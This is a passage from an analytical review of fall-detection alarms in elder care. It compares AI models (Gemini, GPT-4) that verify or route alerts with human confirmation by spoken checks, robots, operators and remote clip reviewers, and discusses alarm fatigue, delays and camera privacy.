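In *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026) gave three Gemini models 81 clips of real patients and compared the models on the 42 clips that all three analysed successfully. Of those 42, 38 showed falls. The researchers work or have worked for LookDeep Health, whose cameras continuously monitor hospital patients at high risk of falling.

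| Model | Falls caught | Other clips correctly ignored (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45% | 4 |

The more cautious models mainly missed subtle falls and falls near furniture, which are probably common among frail people. Only four clips showed no fall, so a model that classified all four correctly could still have a true specificity as low as 40%.

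LookDeep's own software caught 73% of falls in a reviewed sample and raised no false alarms. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that it generates none, but the sample came from recorded falls, so the software had hardly any chance to raise one. Monitoring over days without a fall would be a better test.

### Choosing which nurse to alert

A language model can also help decide who should receive an alert. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, combined fixed rules with GPT-4. Camera software tracked residents and nurses and flagged unusual movements, mainly attempts to stand up. The rules discarded some alerts, for example when a fully dependent resident already had an attendant. GPT-4 then received only text, not video, describing the resident's movement and care needs, the distance to each nurse and how busy the nurses were. It rated the alert's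 priority and chose a nurse.

Nahid and colleagues tested the system on recordings of lunch on seven days at a Japanese dementia-care home, with 28 residents and four nurses. They compared its decisions with the moments when staff had themselves alerted a nurse. The system was 98% accurate, compared with 78% for a version that used only rules and 21% for alerting every nurse.

They also report that the system cut the number of alerts by 72.5% compared with sending every alert to all four nurses, but sending each alert to one nurse chosen at random would cut it by 75%. The reduction is therefore weak evidence of fewer false alarms. The gain in accuracy over the rules is better evidence that GPT-4 helped, at least in choosing the nurse.

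The system did not check for falls, and no nurse received its alerts during the test, so the results can't show whether it reduces alarm fatigue. It discards an alert if the nurse is too far away to arrive before the resident stands up. That rule would be dangerous in a fall detector, because someone who has fallen needs help no matter how far away the nurse is.

### When is the veto worth the missed falls?

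In the 50-resident home described earlier, a detector reports 80 of 100 falls a year. Suppose Gemini rejects all its false alarms and confirms the same share of real ones as in the laboratory, which was 69% with the cautious sentence and 83% without it. The home would then miss about 25 more falls a year with the sentence, or about 14 more without it.

| Detector | False alarms a year | Avoided per extra missed fall, at 69% | Avoided per extra missed fall, at 83% |
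|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per resident a month | 600 | 24 | 44 |
| 0.049 false alarms per resident an hour | 21,500 | 870 | 1,600 |

If the home considers a missed fall 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the veto is worthwhile for the noisy detector but does more harm than good for the quieter one. The calculation favors the veto by assuming it blocks every false alarm. But falls that set off a detector may be more obvious than the average staged fall, so the model might confirm more of them.

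The calculation also assumes that staff answer every alarm. Without the veto, only 12% of the quieter detector's alarms are real. If staff answered only that share of alarms, as most students in Bliss's experiment did, they would respond to about 9 of the 80 reported falls. With the veto, they might respond to nearly all of the 55 falls still reported. The case for the veto therefore depends on whether staff have begun to ignore alarms, which a home could find out by recording staff responses before installing it.

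The model's verdict could also set the urgency of an alert instead of deciding whether to send it. The alert for a confirmed fall would ring immediately, while a rejected clip would start a spoken check-in or wait for a carer to look at it. Gemini's written reasons would speed up the carer's review. When it reported a laboratory fall, the time it gave was within a second of the landing in 99% of cases, so a carer could go straight to the right moment in the clip.

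## What does human confirmation add, and what does it cost?

Asking a person to confirm an alarm can stop most false alarms before they reach carers or the emergency services. In a test on staged videos, a spoken question cut false alarms from 12 to 3. But each check delays help, and someone who is confused or embarrassed may dismiss a real fall. Whoever does the checking also still has to deal with the false alarms.

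### Two ways for a check to fail

An alarm may go through several checks before anyone sets off to help. The wearer can cancel it on the device or answer when a machine or operator asks whether they are all right. A remote reviewer can watch a clip, or care staff can look at an image on a phone. Any of these checks can let a false alarm through or stop a real one.

| Check | A false alarm gets through if | A real alarm stops there if |
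|---|---|---|
| Countdown on the device | the wearer is asleep or doesn't notice it | the wearer cancels by reflex or doesn't want help |
| Spoken question from a machine | the person is deaf, asleep or in another room | the person says they are fine, or the machine mishears |
| Call from an operator | nobody answers | the person plays down the fall |
| Clip watched by a remote reviewer | the picture is unclear | furniture hides the person, or the reviewer's attention has drifted |
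| Image on a carer's phone | the carer has no time to look and goes anyway | the carer glances at it and misjudges it |

The benefits and drawbacks of asking for confirmation depend largely on what the system does when nobody responds. If it calls for help, an unconscious person gets help, but a sleeping person may get an unnecessary ambulance visit. Most systems do this, though an Apple Watch does so only if the wearer has stopped moving.

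Dementia is harder to allow for, because a person who has forgotten the fall may say that nothing is wrong. For residents with dementia, relying on a carer's judgement is safer than relying on the resident's answer.

### Cancelling on the device

Wearers usually know whether they have fallen, so asking them first is quick and takes no one else's time. On an Apple Watch, the check lasts about a minute and a half if the wearer lies still.

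Wearers can cancel a false alarm only if they have enough time and remember how, and most people in Chaudhuri's pendant trial lacked the time or didn't remember. A longer countdown would suit people with stiff hands or poor hearing, but it would also delay help for everyone who had really fallen and couldn't respond.

People may also cancel the call after a real fall, since many who need help don't ask for it. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, Nickels and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of older patients who came to an emergency department after a fall, in which only 16% had used their personal alarm. The people over 90 in Cambridge who chose not to press their alarm might well cancel an automatic call too. How often people cancel after a real fall is unknown, and tests with staged falls can't measure it.

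### Asking aloud

A spoken question helps only if the person can hear it from the floor. *Fall Recognition Based on an IMU Wearable Device and Fall Verification* describes a worn detector that uses a smart speaker to check on the wearer. Older people often don't carry their phones around the house, and a phone is too quiet at a distance. In 2009, before smart speakers, *Development of an automated speech recognition interface for personal emergency response systems* proposed a system that used speech recognition to find out what help a person needed.

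In *Real-Time Fall Monitoring for Seniors via YOLO and Voice Interaction*, Tîrziu, Vasilevschi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of asking a spoken question after a fall is detected. They used 200 staged video sequences, of which 105 showed falls. Two cameras watched a furnished room, and software looked for falls using the positions of the person's joints. When it detected one, a voice assistant asked how the person was. Answering "I'm okay" cancelled the alarm, while a request for help or no reply sent a message to carers.

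The system raised 12 false alarms in the 95 harmless sequences without the confirmation question and three with it. It caught the same share of falls either way. That may not hold for real falls, because people who have fallen may be too proud or too confused to answer truthfully. Nobody in the test had really fallen, and most participants were healthy adults.

The assistant recognises only set keywords, and it works less well in a noisy room or when several people are talking. Tîrziu and colleagues are also inconsistent about their main result, reporting a reduction of about 75% but describing the assistant's precise effect as "unquantified" in their list of limitations.

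In *Privacy-preserving, thermal vision with human in the loop fall detection alert system*, Naser, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) added human confirmation to a coarse thermal sensor, also to reduce false alerts. They report 99.7% accuracy in telling falls from everyday activities. Accuracy doesn't measure how many false alarms the confirmation removed, or how many a household would still get in a month.

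### A robot that asks "Are you okay?"

The four-legged robot in *From Companion to Guardian* waits a shorter time for an answer when the evidence of an emergency is stronger. Its software calculates a risk score:

risk score = 0.55 × fall + 0.35 × lying + 0.25 × eyes closed + 0.50 × distress

Each sign counts as 1 if the software currently detects it and 0 if not, and the total score can't exceed 1. A rapid drop of the body counts as a fall, and phrases such as "I feel dizzy" count as distress. If the score is at least 0.5, the robot asks "Are you okay?" and waits 60 seconds for an answer. The wait is 40 seconds if the score is at least 0.7, and 20 seconds if it is at least 0.9. Lying down or closed eyes alone also start a 60-second wait, although they score less than 0.5.

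A fall with no further evidence scores 0.55, so the person has 60 seconds to answer. If the robot then sees them lying down, the score rises to 0.90 and the wait shrinks to 20 seconds. New evidence can only bring the deadline forward. When one researcher staged these situations, the robot raised the alarm 60 seconds after a fall with no further evidence, 46 seconds after a fall followed by closed eyes, and 27 seconds after a fall followed by lying down.

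All 25 staged trials and 105 software tests went as the designers intended, but they checked the rules and the timing, not how well the robot recognises falls. The camera stood about 1.2 metres from the researcher and was not mounted on the robot.

The designers expect false alarms mainly when someone dozes in a chair or on a sofa and sleeps through the check. Someone who napped in view of the camera every day and never heard the question would cause about 30 false alarms a month. The designers suggest repeating the question and considering the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa. They have not yet tested the robot with ordinary activities or with older people.

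Once a person has said "okay", the robot ignores that they are lying down until they get up, which is risky after a fall. If a man says "okay" out of pride and then finds that he can't stand, staying on the floor won't prompt the robot to ask again, so he would have to call for help himself. Repeating the question every few minutes would be safer.

A mobile robot could also go to a person in another room to ask for confirmation. Zoughalian, Tarakli and colleagues (2026), in *A ROS-Based Multi-Modal Architecture for Fall Detection and Response*, combine a worn sensor with a social robot that checks on the person visually and talks to them. Feilacher, Jakl and colleagues (2025) built a voice assistant and a system for detecting people lying down into a robot vacuum cleaner. Stairs and closed doors would presumably stop either robot.

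### A call-centre operator

Lifeline, an American alarm service, publishes its rules for fall alarms. According to Lifeline's *How Fall Detection Works* (2025), the steps are:

1. When the button detects a fall, it calls the response centre automatically.
2. A specialist talks to the wearer, either through the button or through a base unit in the home, to find out if they need help.
3. If the person says they are fine, the call ends.
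4. If the person needs help or can't respond, the specialist decides whether to contact a relative, a neighbour on the contact list or the emergency services.
5. The specialist stays on the line until help arrives.

An operator, unlike a machine that listens for keywords, can notice that someone sounds breathless or confused, and can send a neighbour instead of an ambulance. The description gives no false-alarm rate. It also gives no time limits for any step, so a customer can't calculate how long an unconscious person would wait. Fall detection costs an extra $15 a month.

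Operators filter out many false alarms. In the Berlin service described earlier, only about 1% of alarms turned out to be emergencies. Unanswered calls are difficult to judge because the wearer may be unconscious, hard of hearing or out of range of the base unit. A wrong guess can cause damage, as when an emergency crew broke down the Korean-speaking woman's door while she was out.

A picture of the room would settle many of these cases. *Smart Home Goal Feature Model* (2023) describes some systems that use a worn detector to flag a possible fall and only then switch on sound and video to verify it. This limits filming to the moments after an alarm, but the video can't show how the person reached the floor.

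### Letting staff see the fall

Video helps only if somebody watches it. *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* (Bayen, 2017) describes a three-month pilot in a Californian home for people with dementia. The pilot used 43 cameras, placed in the common areas and in ten of the 40 bedrooms. Researchers identified the falls, and managers could replay the previous 72 hours of video on a mobile app.

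For the first seven weeks, managers hardly ever looked at the footage because they were busy running the home and saw little value in it. Their interest grew after the cameras recorded a resident lying on the floor without help for almost three hours in the daytime. The system did not send alerts, so it could not shorten the time the resident spent there.

The cameras recorded 16 falls, including three that staff had not known about. In all three, the resident had got up alone. Staff used the footage to judge injuries and to find hazards such as slippery bedding. Falls across the home dropped from about 12 a month to two in the last month, but this is weak evidence because it rests on a single month and one woman accounted for ten of the 16 recorded falls.

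The later study by Bayen and colleagues added alerts. They placed cameras in the bedrooms of 66 residents in six Californian dementia-care facilities. At first the cameras only recorded, and then staff received footage of falls once a week for four months. In the last four months, staff also got a phone call as soon as the software detected a fall, and could watch the footage in an app.

| | Recording only | Weekly footage | Immediate alerts |
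|---|---|---|---|
| Average time until staff arrived | 35.3 minutes | 15.9 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Median time until staff arrived | 7.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Average time on the floor | 43.2 minutes | 22.9 minutes | 13.6 minutes |

Eight of 26 residents who fell in the first period spent more than an hour on the floor, compared with none of 141 in the last. The alerts probably helped end the longest waits. But the average wait had already halved before staff received any alerts, and the median did not improve afterwards. Staff may have started checking on residents more often after seeing the footage. The study had no control group, and several researchers worked for SafelyYou, which makes the system.

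Even when an alarm is correct, footage helps staff see how serious the fall was. Of 272 falls with complete video, 93 were slow, deliberate descents to the floor, and only 22 needed medical attention. Bayen and colleagues cite an earlier study by their group in which reviewing footage was associated with 72% fewer emergency department visits.

The software reported a fall when any part of anyone's body other than the feet touched the floor. A carer kneeling to fasten a resident's shoe would fit that description, but Bayen and colleagues don't report how many false alarms staff received or how long it took to dismiss them.

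Checking an image on a phone is quick only when the caregiver's hands are free. If a nursing assistant is lifting a resident, the alert either interrupts her or waits until she has finished.

### How many clips would a reviewer see?

Suppose a reviewer checks every alarm from the 50-resident home described earlier, where people fall 100 times a year and the detector catches 80 of those falls. Suppose the reviewer takes two minutes per clip, including the time to notice and open it, and correctly judges 95% of the clips that show a fall and 95% of those that don't.

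| False alarms per resident | Clips per eight-hour shift | Reviewing time per shift | False clips per real fall | Share of alarms passed to staff that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 an hour | 20 | 39 minutes | 268 | 7% |
| 1 a week | 2.5 | 5 minutes | 33 | 37% |
| 1 a month | 0.6 | 1 minute | 7.5 | 72% |

If each resident has one false alarm a month, the reviewer would stop 570 of the 600 false alarms a year and wrongly reject four real alarms. The reviewer would avoid about 140 false alarms for each extra missed fall, compared with 24 to 44 for the Gemini check in the same home. This advantage depends on the assumed 95%, which nobody has measured.

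With the noisiest detector, even this reviewer would forward 14 false alarms to staff for every real fall. Staff would get about three alarms a day instead of 59, but they would still have good reason to doubt them.

The two-minute check also delays help for everyone who has really fallen. In the last period of the study by Bayen and colleagues, it would have raised the average time on the floor from 13.6 to 15.6 minutes, a small increase compared with a long lie of an hour. The delay matters more where staff already come quickly. In the English homes with ceiling lamps, it would raise the average wait from just under three minutes to almost five.

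The delay grows if the reviewer falls behind. One person checking clips from ten such homes with the noisiest detector would get about 197 clips a shift, which would take six and a half hours to review. If alarms arrived at random, clips would wait an average of about four and a half minutes before the reviewer opened them, bringing the average total delay to six and a half minutes. With 13 homes, clips would arrive faster than the reviewer could watch them.

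A home could instead alert staff immediately and let the reviewer cancel the alert. Review would not delay help for residents who had fallen, but staff would receive every false alarm again, and a cancellation might come when they were nearly at the resident's door.

### Does the reviewer get alarm fatigue instead?

Human confirmation shifts the burden of false alarms from nurses to a reviewer. With the noisiest detector, the reviewer watches 268 harmless clips for each real fall, the same ratio that would lead a nurse to distrust the alarm. A reviewer who has stopped expecting falls may reject a real one after a glance. This is worse than a nurse responding slowly, because staff never learn that there was an alarm.

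Opening a clip takes less effort than walking to a room, and a reviewer with no other duties doesn't have to leave a resident to do it. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people who could check alarms kept checking them even when 90% were false, but many stopped when they had a third task. A dedicated reviewer may therefore stay more attentive than a nurse who looks at clips between medication rounds. But those experiments lasted minutes, and at least one alarm in ten was real.

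There seem to be no long-term studies of people who review fall clips. The closest is Bayen's pilot, in which managers ignored the footage until a serious incident. They were not receiving alarms, so their behaviour is better evidence of competing work than of distrust of alarms.

A monitoring service could measure its reviewers' attention by mixing recordings of known falls into the ordinary clips and counting how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers would also see real falls more often than the once every 14 shifts they would otherwise see from a 50-resident home.

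### Watching people in their bedrooms

Clips of falls are often intimate. In Bayen and colleagues' study, almost two-thirds of falls in private rooms happened between 8 pm and 8 am, when people are likely to be in nightclothes or partly undressed. The clips can also show visitors and care staff, who may not have agreed to a stranger watching them.

Residents with severe dementia can't give informed consent, so in both Californian studies a legal representative, usually a relative, decided for them. The researchers still did not install a camera if the resident objected in words or by gesture. They put no cameras in bathrooms, recorded no sound and marked the doors of monitored bedrooms. In the pilot, they also removed cameras and destroyed the recordings if a participant later withdrew, and anyone could unplug a camera by following the instructions on its tag.

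Under the pilot's procedure, if a clip suggested abuse or neglect, or showed sexual activity, a dementia-care nurse decided whether to inform the home's management or adult protective services before the researchers deleted the clip. A commercial review service would need a similar rule, because its reviewers would eventually see such footage.

Consent limits how many falls video can confirm. In the pilot, 15 of 38 families came to the information meeting, and ten agreed to take part. In the later study, 66 of 193 residents (34%) took part. According to *Robots in Nursing Homes*, 66% to 75% of nursing home falls happen in the resident's room. If participating residents fell as often as everyone else, bedroom cameras could show at most about a quarter of a home's falls. The share would be higher if families agreed mainly when a resident was already falling often.

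Spoken checks raise privacy questions too. Tîrziu and colleagues say their system processes everything locally, but it uses Google's speech recognition service, which normally runs on Google's servers. The four-legged robot's software processes sound and video on a nearby laptop and stores neither.

Some products protect privacy by never sending a picture. HomeGuardian, described in *Smart Home Goal Feature Model*, analyses images inside the device and sends only an alert, so nobody can check the alarm without calling or visiting. As a compromise, the PrivacyLens camera uses ordinary and thermal images to find people and replaces them with stick figures, according to *PrivacyLens Delivers Truly Private Video Monitoring*.

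Coarse thermal images also look anonymous, but Naser (2022), in *Privacy-preserving Human Behaviour Monitoring Through Thermal Vision*, warns that software might restore identifying detail. He trained a neural network to take a 32-by-24-point thermal image and predict a high-resolution camera's image of the same scene, which he had first shrunk to 32 by 24 points as well. On test images of people, the predictions correlated closely with the real images (0.92). But the network never had to recover fine detail such as a face, so the test doesn't show that a reviewer or a thief could identify someone from a coarse clip.

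Even anonymous clips show when a person goes to bed, who visits and how often they get up at night. In a care home, the room number is enough to identify the resident. Removing detail also makes the clips less useful, since a stick figure can show a reviewer that someone is on the floor but not that they are bleeding.
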